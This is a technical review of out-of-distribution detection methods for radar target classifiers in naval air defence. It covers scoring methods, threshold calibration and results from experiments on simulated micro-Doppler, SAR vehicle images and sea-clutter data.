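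The score fails when all the logits are unusually low but the differences between them are normal. Suppose contact A produces logits of 9 for missile, 2 for airliner and 1 for drone, while contact B produces 4, −3 and −4. Each of B's logits is 5 lower than A's, but the differences between classes are the same, so the classifier reports "missile" with 99.9% probability for both. ODIN, which *SABRE* (2026) lists among the early post-hoc detectors, refines the score by dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax and by altering the input slightly. The division cannot separate A from B because the differences between classes remain the same for both contacts.

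Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits. They call it energy, and in its simplest form it is

energy = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

The part after the minus sign is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is always slightly above the largest logit. It is about 9.0 for contact A and 4.0 for contact B, so a detector that flags anything below 6 would accept A and flag B. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. This subtraction removes the difference in overall logit level between the two contacts, leaving about −0.001 for both. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. Their network, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the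 log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

Proponents of the energy score, which is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, argue that training makes it a measure of familiarity. Each training step on a known contact raises the logit of the correct type and lowers the others. The largest logit dominates the log-sum-exp, so the log-sum-exp rises too. The argument is reasonable for known contacts, but no training step teaches the network to give unfamiliar ones low logits. Adding 5 to every logit for a contact would leave the classifier's probabilities, and therefore its training penalty, unchanged. The level of the logits is a by-product of training, and a new missile with strong missile-like features could produce high logits.

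The largest logit alone can also serve as a score, and would also separate A from B. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), higher values for the remaining logits make a contact look less familiar under the softmax score but more familiar under energy, and which treatment works better depends on the network. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each type's average logit, estimated from known data, before calculating energy. If airliners dominate the data and the airliner logit averages 3, a contact's airliner logit of 4 becomes 1.

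### Distances between features

The logits keep only the information that helps choose among known types. A detector that uses the features may detect other differences, such as an echo pattern that no known type produces.

One way to use them is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a contact's features lie from the average features of a type and counts distance less in directions in which features vary a lot. Müller and Hein credit its use for OOD detection to Lee and colleagues (2018). If f is the contact's list of features, μ is the average for a type, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the distance (in squared form) is

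(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The detector calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from the contact to each type's average and keeps the smallest result. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds the results. Suppose a type has an average of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1. A contact at (2, 3) scores 4 ÷ 4 + 9 ÷ 1 = 10, and a contact at (4, 1) scores 16 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 1 = 5. If the features follow a normal distribution, 1% of the type's own contacts score above 9.21, so a detector with that threshold flags (2, 3) and accepts (4, 1). In straight-line distance, (4, 1) is farther from the average, at 4.1 against 3.6, but most of its difference is in the first feature, which varies more within the type.

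The method needs no retraining, only labelled training examples to estimate the averages and the covariance. All types usually share one covariance matrix, in which each type counts in proportion to its number of examples. This is a drawback for naval data, where airliners are common. Suppose 99% of the examples are airliners with a variance of 1 in some feature, and 1% are helicopters with a variance of 9. The shared variance is then 1.08, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary contacts would flag about 37% of the helicopters.

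Müller and Hein found that in many image networks the features are far from normally distributed. The length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features) varies much more than the method assumes, and inputs with short vectors get small distances even when they are unfamiliar. Plain black images can escape detection this way because they barely activate the network. Müller and Hein propose dividing each vector by its length before measuring distance, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If weak radar echoes also produced short vectors, the uncorrected method would tend to accept small or distant drones as familiar, though the tests covered only images.

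A nearest-neighbour detector avoids assumptions about the shape of the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the features of the training examples, scaled to length one, and score a new input's strangeness by its distance to the k-th closest example. They used k = 50 for a network trained on 50,000 images of ten kinds. The detector needs memory for the stored features and a fast search, but 50,000 examples with 512 features each take up only about 100 megabytes.

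The choice of k matters for rare types. With k = 1, a single stray record in the training data, such as an earlier missile that an analyst labelled "airliner", would make the next missile of that kind look familiar. A larger k protects against this, but if the training data contain only ten examples of a known missile and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour must belong to another type. The detector may then flag all such missiles as unfamiliar, even though the classifier identifies them accurately.

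Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used distance to give the classifier an "unknown" label. Their method, OpenMax, works with the logits, which they call the activation vector, because the whole pattern of logits contains information about similarity. A real hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, for example, while an image that fools the network may raise only one. OpenMax has four steps:

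1. For each type, average the logits of the training examples that the classifier labelled correctly.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new input, use the curve to estimate the probability that it is an outlier for each of the highest-scoring types, and move a corresponding share of each type's logit to "unknown".
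4. Apply softmax to the revised list. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

In a simplified version that revises only the top type's logit, contact A has logits of 9, 2 and 1. If it has a 20% probability of being an outlier among missiles, the missile logit falls from 9 to 7.2 and the 1.8 removed becomes the logit for "unknown". The classifier still reports "missile", with a probability of 99%. If the outlier probability is 60%, the missile logit falls to 3.6 and "unknown" gets 5.4, which gives "unknown" a probability of 83%.

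OpenMax needs no retraining, but Bendale and Boult tuned its settings with a sample of unknown images. They also acknowledge that it is unlikely to reject a close variant of a known class, such as an unfamiliar species of shark. A new missile derived from an old one presents the same kind of problem. Bendale and Boult's network had 1,000 classes, so its logits formed a detailed pattern. A naval classifier with four types produces only four logits, which give OpenMax much less information for recognising an unusual pattern.

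*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) combines logits and features. It divides the features into the part that determines the predicted type's logit and a residual that does not affect it. Suppose the missile logit equals the first of two features. Contacts at (3, 4) and (3, −4) then have the same missile logit, but their residuals, (0, 4) and (0, −4), point in opposite directions. If the residuals of known missiles usually point the same way as (0, 4), the contact at (3, −4) is suspicious. The detector measures how closely a residual matches the usual direction, standardises this measure and the energy score to the same scale, and adds them. In the paper's largest tests, about 13 training examples per class were enough to estimate the usual direction, so the method would suit types for which a navy has few records.

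Adding the scores lets one cancel the other, so Yang and colleagues are only partly right that either one can trigger a detection. For example, a contact whose logits are two standard deviations better than average and whose residual is two standard deviations worse gets a total of zero, like an average known contact. A detector that flagged a contact whenever either score was extreme would catch it, but would also raise more false alarms.

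No single score has been best for every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested detection methods on images in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* and found that the leading methods changed with the kind of network and with how far the unfamiliar images were from the known ones. However, they could predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's training features, without any OOD examples. This would be valuable to a navy, which has no examples of the next missile, if it also worked on radar data. *SABRE* notes that researchers often assume that a detector which does well on a benchmark will do equally well in use, but the changing rankings are a good reason to doubt this.

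### Disagreement between networks

Engineers can also train several classifiers and compare their outputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this as a way to estimate uncertainty. The classifiers in a deep ensemble have the same design and training data but start from different random settings, so they learn somewhat different rules. Their outputs should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may differ for a contact unlike the training data because each classifier extrapolates differently.

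Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on. The network then processes the same contact perhaps 30 times with different units missing, and the detector compares the 30 answers. An ensemble of five needs five rounds of training and five calculations per contact, while Monte Carlo dropout needs one round of training (with dropout) but more calculations per contact. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Gal and Ghahramani (2016).

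Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two types it runs from 0 bits, when one type is certain, to 1 bit, when both have a probability of 0.5. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard way to divide the uncertainty of an ensemble:

entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the answers + disagreement

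The average entropy, or aleatoric uncertainty, reflects noise that makes every member's prediction uncertain, as when two known types look alike at long range. Disagreement between members, or epistemic uncertainty, reflects uncertainty about which rule is right. The table shows the results for two members that classify inputs as "missile" or "airliner".

| The members' probabilities of "missile" | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
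|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The first two rows both average 50%, so a crew that saw only the average could not tell them apart. If the members all give 50%, a closer look at the contact may resolve the uncertainty, because they agree on what the measurements mean. If they give 98% and 2%, the training data did not determine how to classify such a contact, and a human should probably check it.

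The last row would be the dangerous one if the contact were a new weapon, because the members learned from the same examples and can share a mistake. If speed alone separated missiles from airliners in the training data, every member may have learned to rely on speed, and all of them would label a slow new missile "airliner" with high confidence. Adding more members would not help. Even when members do disagree, they disagree about which known label is right, not about whether the contact is new.

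### Models of the ordinary data

A classifier learns p(type | measurements), but a separate model can estimate p(measurements), the probability of seeing such measurements among ordinary contacts. The usual strangeness score is −log p(measurements). In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the classifier called both the ordinary missile and the unknown contact "missile" with 99% probability. Their likelihoods, averaged over the two known types, are 0.101 and 0.00000000101, which give clearly different strangeness scores of 2.3 and 20.7.

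Such a model can learn from unlabelled recordings, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. With a few measurements, such as speed and height, engineers can estimate the probabilities quite directly. A range profile or a micro-Doppler signature contains hundreds of numbers, so the model has to be a large neural network. Its likelihoods may depend more on details such as background noise than on the object, so a low score does not prove that a contact is familiar.

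Reconstruction methods instead score an input without using probabilities. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary data should rebuild ordinary inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

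Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, built a reconstruction-based detector for a small indoor radar. They trained it only on people walking and tested whether it would flag other moving objects, such as robot vacuum cleaners, fans and swinging laundry. Each radar frame is a 64-by-64-point image showing range against speed. The system cuts the frame into four patches, compresses each patch from 1,024 points to 128 numbers, and then rebuilds it. Besides the reconstruction error, the system uses a second score, calculated by adding the four compressed codes and taking the log-sum-exp of the result. This score doesn't need the decoder, and the network without it occupies 641 kilobytes.

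Averaging the error over a frame could hide a small target, which matters more at sea than in a room. If the autoencoder fails to rebuild a drone that covers 10 of the 4,096 points, with an error of 0.5 at each, the drone adds 10 × 0.25 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.0006, to the mean squared error. Rough seas that cause an error of only 0.05 at every point add 0.0025, about four times as much, so the detector would respond more to the weather than to the drone. Scoring only the area around each tracked contact would reduce the problem if the radar had already detected the drone.

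Each of these methods reduces a contact to one number, so rough seas and a new drone may receive the same score. Jaziri and colleagues tried to tell kinds of shift apart with DISC, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data in many small steps. DISC compares the input with the model's version of it at several noise levels, using several measures of similarity, and so produces a list of numbers. The list differs between an input with the wrong large shapes and one with the wrong fine texture. This could help a crew to tell bad weather from a new weapon, but the tests covered only images and tables of data. Running many denoising steps for every contact would also take more computing than a single pass through a classifier.

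### Training with example outliers

The post-hoc methods rely on whatever the classifier happened to learn about known types. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Engineers add a second set of examples that belong to none of the known types and train the network to give every type the same probability for them. In the form given by Li and colleagues, the training penalty is

total penalty = penalty on known examples + α × penalty on outliers

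where α sets how much the outliers count. With three types, the target for an outlier is one third each. If the network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the outlier penalty is 3.08, and as the probabilities become equal it falls to its minimum of 1.10. After training, engineers can use the maximum softmax probability as before, and it should now be low for inputs that resemble the outliers.

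Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy, with one limit for known examples and another for outliers. Suppose known examples should have an energy of −8 or less and outliers −5 or more. A known example at −6 is 2 above its limit and adds 2² = 4 to the penalty. An outlier at −7 is 2 below its limit and also adds 4. Examples that meet their limits add nothing. Suitable limits depend on the classifier. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests the method on a plant-disease classifier, sets them from the energies the classifier already gives to known and unfamiliar images.

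A navy could train a classifier on many kinds of outliers, including birds, weather clutter, balloons and simulated missiles with altered shapes, but this may not help it detect the next real weapon. Li and colleagues tested a related method in which the classifier has an extra "unknown" class. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By analogy, a classifier trained with birds as outliers might learn to reject balloons but still accept a new missile as a known type.

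Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, apparently because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many inputs. A ship's classifier could therefore label familiar aircraft less reliably in heavy rain, so engineers would have to test that as well as the detection of new types.

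### Choosing a threshold

A strangeness score becomes a warning only when someone chooses a threshold. Sun and colleagues choose theirs so that the detector accepts a high share of known examples, typically 95%, and the choice does not depend on OOD data. Conformal p-values make this procedure more exact. Engineers set aside ordinary contacts that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and calculate their scores. For a new contact, the p-value is

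p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of calibration scores)

If 9 of 999 calibration contacts score at least as high as the new one, p = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01. A detector that flags contacts with p of 0.01 or less falsely flags at most 1% of ordinary contacts on average. This holds for any score, even a bad one, because an ordinary contact is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags only the top ten.

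The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new ordinary contact and the calibration contacts could swap places without changing the statistics. The guarantee fails if the calibration contacts come from the open ocean and the ship sails to a coast where ordinary contacts score higher. It also fails if the calibration set is 1,000 echoes from ten airliners, because echoes from the same aircraft resemble one another, so the set is equivalent to closer to ten independent examples than 1,000.

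Even when exchangeability holds, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 999 contacts, the true rate for a particular set typically lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Lower rates need more calibration data, because the smallest p-value that 999 contacts can produce is 0.001. A navy that wanted one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary contacts would need at least 99,999 calibration contacts.

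The average can also hide a problem with one type of contact. If 1% of ordinary contacts are friendly helicopters, a detector could flag all of them and nothing else and still satisfy the guarantee. A separate calibration set for each type would prevent this. But with only 20 recorded helicopters, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05, so the detector could never flag a contact as unusual for a helicopter at the 1% level.

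Conformal p-values can limit the false-alarm rate but not the rate of missed threats, which depends on how well the underlying score separates unfamiliar contacts from familiar ones. A new missile that closely resembles an old one might have a p-value of 0.5. A detector with random scores would meet a 1% limit on false alarms while missing 99% of new weapons.

### Evidence from a whole track and from other sensors

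A radar measures a contact repeatedly, so a detector can combine weak evidence from many measurements. Suppose scores for ordinary contacts average 0 and scores for a new weapon average 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement gives an AUROC of only 0.64. If the errors of successive measurements are independent, averaging 16 of them reduces the noise by a factor of four and raises the AUROC to 0.92.

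An antenna that turns once every four seconds needs about a minute for 16 looks. If a sea-skimming missile arrives 83 seconds after it appears, the crew has about 20 seconds left to act. The looks are also unlikely to be independent, because an approaching missile presents much the same angle each time and an unusual but harmless aircraft looks unusual each time. If the errors on different looks have a correlation of 0.5, the 16 looks give less information than two independent ones, and the AUROC is only 0.69.

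Flagging a track as soon as one look seems strange would be faster but produce more false alarms. If looks are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 15% of ordinary tracks would trigger a flag within 16 looks. Engineers can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for each look, but the detector then reacts more slowly to a real threat.

Unlike combining strangeness scores, combining the classifier's labels over time can produce a high probability for a known type even when the object fits none of them. If each observation of an unknown object is twice as likely for a missile as for an airliner, ten observations multiply the odds of "missile" by 1,024. Starting from even odds, the probability of "missile" rises to 99.9%, however poorly the object fits either type. A system that combines labels over time therefore also needs to combine a measure of fit.

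Different sensors can provide more independent evidence than repeated measurements from one sensor. Two networks trained on the same radar data may make the same mistakes, but heat and radar reflections depend on different properties of the object, so a new weapon designed to look ordinary on radar may still look unusual in infrared. If a radar classifier gives "missile" a probability of 0.9 and an infrared classifier gives it 0.1, the entropy formula yields a disagreement of 0.53 bits.

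The disagreement does not show that the contact is new, because the tracker may have joined measurements of two objects or one sensor may be faulty. Comparing many contacts helps to identify the cause. Suppose a fault adds 10,000 feet to every height that the radar measures. If radar heights and the heights that airliners report by transponder each have a standard error of 300 feet, the difference is more than 20 standard deviations. A difference this large for every airliner almost certainly comes from the radar, while one that appears for a single contact is a reason to examine that contact. Often there will be no second measurement to compare, because a missile has no transponder and cloud may block the infrared sensor.

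### Drift across many contacts

Some shifts make each contact only slightly unusual. A receiver that slowly loses sensitivity, or a move to a coast with more clutter, may raise every score a little without pushing any contact over the threshold. A cumulative-sum monitor adds up these small differences from one contact to the next:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − allowance)

The allowance is slightly above the average score of ordinary contacts, so the total usually stays near zero. Suppose ordinary scores average 1, the allowance is 1.5 and the monitor sounds an alarm when the total exceeds 5. If a fault raises the average score to 2, each contact adds about 0.5, and the alarm sounds after roughly 11 contacts. A higher alarm level would reduce false alarms but delay detection of a real change.

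The same monitor can miss a single dangerous contact. One missile with a score of 5 adds 3.5 to the total, which is too little to trigger an alarm, and the next seven ordinary contacts bring the total back to zero. An alarm shows that the stream as a whole has changed but does not identify any contact as the cause. A ship therefore needs a detector for single contacts as well as this monitor. Engineers can also run such a monitor on the classifier's labels, since a rising share of "missile" labels may reveal label shift even when every missile looks familiar.

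An alarm is a reason to distrust the current thresholds, because the calibration contacts no longer represent what the ship is meeting. Recalibrating on recent contacts can make the detector miss new weapons, because those contacts may include some of them. Suppose a detector scores a new kind of drone higher than any ordinary contact, so that it flags every such drone at the 1% level. If 20 of these drones enter a calibration set of 999 unrecognised, the next one is equally likely to rank anywhere in the top 21. The detector flags a contact only if it ranks in the top ten, so it would now catch fewer than half of these drones.

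## Experiments on image benchmarks and radar data

Researchers developed most OOD detectors on photographs, and standard tests still use photographs. In a typical test, a network learns the ten classes of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then receives images from other sources. For CIFAR-10, Bauw and colleagues give handwritten digits as an example of far-OOD inputs and treat distinguishing one of the ten classes from the other nine as a near-OOD task. The OpenOOD benchmark runs many detectors on the same networks and images and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Near-OOD scores are usually lower, and they are more relevant to detecting a new missile that resembles an old one.

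An average over a whole benchmark can hide this difference. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on three far-OOD sets and 0.70 on one near-OOD set averages 0.91, and so ranks above a detector that scores 0.90 on all four. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best detectors change with the network and with how unfamiliar the images are. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, write that most algorithms and benchmarks deal only with new classes, although a known class seen under new conditions can also mislead a classifier.

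"Unknown" has a looser meaning in radar experiments, where it can refer to an object of a new type, a familiar object under changed conditions, or any object if the detector has learned only clutter. The same score is more useful to a ship's crew in some of these cases than in others.

### New types in simulated micro-Doppler

Bauw and colleagues tested detectors on their simulated helicopter-like targets, which have one, two, four or six rotor blades. In one set of tests they treated one type as ordinary and the other three as unknown, and in another they treated two types as ordinary. The unknown types differed from the ordinary ones only in their number of blades.

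The detectors received the signatures in one of two forms. The spectral input is an image of 64 successive Doppler spectra, from which the researchers erased all but the strongest Doppler bins. The covariance input is a table of how the strengths of different Doppler bins vary together over the 64 bursts. Older statistical methods used both forms, but the neural networks used only the spectral form because a network built for covariance tables learned nothing useful.

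The main neural method, Deep SVDD, learns to map ordinary signatures to points close to a fixed centre, and a signature's distance from the centre is its strangeness score. The best of the older methods, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around a signature with the density around its neighbours. The table gives their average AUROC over ten runs.

| Method and training data | One ordinary type | Two ordinary types |
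|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, spectral input | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Local outlier factor, covariance input | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Local outlier factor, covariance input compressed by a method suited to such tables | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Deep SVDD, spectral input | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Deep SVDD, with 1% unknown types mixed in as ordinary | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Deep SVDD, with rotated copies of ordinary signatures as artificial anomalies | 0.87 | 0.84 |
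| Deep SVDD, with 1% labelled anomalies | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Deep SVDD, with labelled anomalies and rotated copies | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The covariance input helped the older methods, but the experiment can't show which input is better for a neural network, because no network succeeded with both. One older method, which looks for outliers along random directions in the data, scored only 0.34 with the specially compressed covariance tables, meaning it usually ranked the unknown types as more ordinary than the type treated as normal.

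An AUROC of 0.83 can accompany a high false-positive rate. If the scores of ordinary and unknown signatures followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 would correspond to an FPR95 of about 62%, compared with about 25% for an AUROC of 0.95.

The effect of labelled anomalies is the most useful result for a navy. Each type had about 2,700 training signatures, so 1% is about 27 examples. When the researchers labelled those examples as anomalies and trained the network to push them away from the centre, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, but it fell to 0.81 when they left the same share of anomalies unlabelled among the ordinary data. A few records of a strange contact can therefore improve a detector if an analyst notices and labels them, or make it worse if they go unnoticed in the training data.

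Part of the gain comes from the design of the test. The labelled anomalies all belonged to one of the unknown types, and that type also appeared in the test. With one ordinary type, about a third of the "unknown" test signatures were therefore of a type the network had seen. The overall AUROC is the average over the three unknown types, so even if the network perfectly detected the type it had seen, the other two must have averaged at least 0.91. That is well above 0.83, so the labelled examples also helped with types the network had never seen. But those types were also rotorcraft, and 27 examples of a helicopter might do little to help the network detect a missile.

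The researchers also trained each network for 300 passes through the data and reported the test result from the pass with the best AUROC on a validation set that contained the unknown types. A navy could not choose when to stop training this way, because it has no examples of the unfamiliar weapons it would need to detect.

The signatures contained receiver noise but no clutter, and cleaning the spectral input removed most of the background. Bauw and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic test would use fewer training signatures, coarser Doppler spectra, a varying number of pulses and unequal numbers of signatures across the ordinary types. All of these changes would probably lower the scores.

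### Measured radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground by combining the echoes that a radar collects as its aircraft or satellite moves. Its targets differ from those of a ship's air-defence radar, but it has a public set of measured military signatures, which air surveillance lacks. MSTAR, as the set is called, contains images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers can train a classifier on some of these types and use the rest as unknowns.

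Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested five different choices of held-out vehicles. They kept the network design the same and used a quarter of the available training images. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour and OpenMax methods.

| Vehicles held out as unknown | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | OpenMax |
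|---|---|---|---|
| D7 bulldozer, T-62 and T-72 tanks, ZIL-131 truck, ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| The other five: 2S1 howitzer, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BRDM-2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The first two rows use the same ten vehicles but swap the known and unknown halves. With the swap, the Mahalanobis detector went from a good result to slightly worse than chance, and its FPR95 rose from 32% to 94%, possibly because a network learns only the features it needs to separate its known types. It can tell a bulldozer from a truck and a tank by coarse differences in size and shape, but these may not separate an unfamiliar armoured carrier from the known vehicles.

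The ranking of the methods depends on the choice. The first choice alone would suggest that Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three methods and works well on radar images, but with the fourth choice it scores 0.46 and nearest neighbours score 0.91. The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. When Lee and Kim used all the training images for the first choice, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.95 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.93. With only 5% of the images, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.80 respectively.

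Lee and Kim's own method subtracts the features of pairs of images before scoring them. If two images share the same kind of background, the subtraction removes some of it and leaves more of the difference between the vehicles. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector for four of the five choices, with the largest gain for the fourth, from 0.46 to 0.87. For the hardest choice, the AUROC reached only 0.63. Lee and Kim warn that the AUROC may vary considerably with a scaling factor, which they set to 120 without optimising it.

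Their thresholds failed even where the AUROC was high. They set the threshold for each vehicle type at the highest score among its training images. With all the training images, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.93, but at these thresholds it caught only 9% of the unknown vehicles while accepting 99% of the known ones. With a tenth of the images, it caught every unknown vehicle but rejected 98% of the known ones, probably because the network had fitted its few training images so closely that nearly every new image scored as unfamiliar. A separate calibration set of known vehicles would have revealed the high rejection rate before the test.

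Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, instead change the training by giving each known vehicle a learned "reciprocal point" that represents everything other than that vehicle. Training pushes images of the vehicle away from its point, and the classifier rejects an image that lies too close to the point of its predicted type. They also design the network's first layer around how simple metal shapes reflect radar. This layer raised ordinary classification accuracy by 9.4 percentage points with 20 training images, but by only 0.7 points with 80. The benefit was greatest where the training data left out many viewing angles, as it usually does for a foreign missile.

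Xiao and colleagues describe the difficulty of an open-set test by its "openness", which depends only on the number of types in training and in the test:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training types ÷ (training types + test types)]

With five vehicles in training and ten in the test, openness is 1 − √(10 ÷ 15), or about 0.18. The first three of Lee and Kim's choices all have this openness, but the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.91, 0.45 and 0.72 on them. Openness does not account for how closely the unknown types resemble the known ones, so two tests with equal openness can differ greatly in difficulty.

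The MSTAR images are also unusually alike. Xiao and colleagues trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and tested on images taken from 15 degrees, and for each type they list the same individual vehicle in both sets. They had between 232 and 299 training images of each vehicle, taken from all around it, or one every 1.2 to 1.6 degrees if the angles are evenly spaced. Every test image of a known vehicle therefore has a training image of the same vehicle from almost the same direction. Ordinary deep networks reach up to 99% accuracy under these conditions. In use, a classifier would have to recognise a different tank of the same type, perhaps with extra equipment on its turret and from an angle missing from the training data. A detector would be more likely to wrongly flag that tank as unfamiliar.

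### Range profiles and drone radio signals

The choice of angles matters even more for high-resolution range profiles. If a radar with 30 cm slices views a ten-metre-wide aircraft from the front, a turn of only 1.7 degrees moves one wingtip a full slice closer than the other and begins to change the profile. A full circle contains about 210 such steps, before counting changes in the angle from above or below. Any test on range profiles has to deal with this problem, including an earlier comparison of anomaly detectors by Bauw and colleagues from 2020.

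A radar may record 100 range profiles in the few seconds that an aircraft flies straight towards it, all from nearly the same angle. If an engineer assigns these profiles at random to training and testing, nearly every test profile will have a close copy in the training data. The detector will then seem to raise few false alarms, but it may flag the same aircraft as new when the aircraft returns from another direction. An open-set test on range profiles therefore needs to keep each flight entirely in training or entirely in testing, and it should include known aircraft from angles that the training data lack. Otherwise the results cannot show whether the detector responds to a new type or to a new angle.

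Receivers can also recognise a drone by the radio signals it exchanges with its operator. The natural way to test them on unknowns is to hold out some drone models from training, but the receiver detects the radio, not the airframe. If two models carry the same radio, a receiver trained on one will probably accept the other as familiar, even if its size and payload are very different. A test with ten drone models that share four kinds of radio therefore includes only four substantially different signals. Conversely, a software update can change the signal of a familiar drone and cause the detector to flag it as new. A one-way attack drone that follows a programmed route may send no signal at all, leaving the classifier with nothing to score. Even a perfect result on unknown radio signals would therefore be little evidence of protection against that drone.

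### Familiar vehicles under changed conditions

Rainey and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, the US Air Force and a contractor, studied how classifiers perform when conditions change but the vehicles stay the same. They trained classifiers on SAMPLE, a set of simulated SAR images of ten vehicles, and tested them on the measured MSTAR images that the simulations were made to match. A navy that has only a computer model of a foreign missile would be in a similar position.

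Classifiers trained on the plain simulated images labelled only 11% to 26% of the measured images correctly, when guessing among ten types would give about 10%. Rainey and colleagues raised the accuracy to between 73% and 92% by adding strong random noise to the simulated images during training. The noise probably made the networks rely less on the background and on individual pixels. But they chose the amount of noise by trying several levels on measured images of the same vehicles. Without measured data, a navy would have to guess how much noise to add to its simulated images of missiles.

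They then applied the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those used in training. The table shows the range across four networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values.

| Test images | Flagged as OOD | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
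| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, from a similar height angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, from about 30 degrees (two vehicles) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, and pure noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The detector worked perfectly on the photographs and the pure noise, which were far-OOD. On the radar images, its flags predicted the classifier's mistakes poorly. It flagged many more of the clean simulated images than of the measured ones, although the classifiers did better on the clean images. Among the 114 measured images from 30 degrees, the network with the most flags also had the highest accuracy, though small differences mean little with so few images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection cannot replace a measure of classifier performance.

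In one network, 78% of the flagged measured images had the correct label, compared with 92% of the accepted ones, so a person checking the flagged images would have found errors more often than in a random sample. But across the networks, the accepted images still contained between 44% and 77% of all the wrong labels on the measured images, and a crew that trusted every unflagged label would have missed those errors.

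These results also cast doubt on training a naval detector on measured contacts and then testing it on simulated signatures of a new missile. If the detector flagged nearly all of them, it might be responding to the missile or merely to the simulation. Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged up to 92% of images of familiar vehicles because the images lacked noise. An engineer would therefore also need to simulate familiar aircraft with the same software. If the detector flagged those just as often, the test would provide no evidence that it can detect new missiles.

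### Any object against sea clutter

Other experiments apply the term "OOD detection" to the older task of finding an object in clutter. Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder only on simulated clutter and noise, so that a large reconstruction error indicates something other than clutter. They used 5,000 separate clutter samples to set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, then measured how often the detector found targets of different strengths. It did better than standard adaptive detectors when the simulation combined spiky clutter with receiver noise, but in spiky clutter alone it detected weak targets less often than some classical methods.

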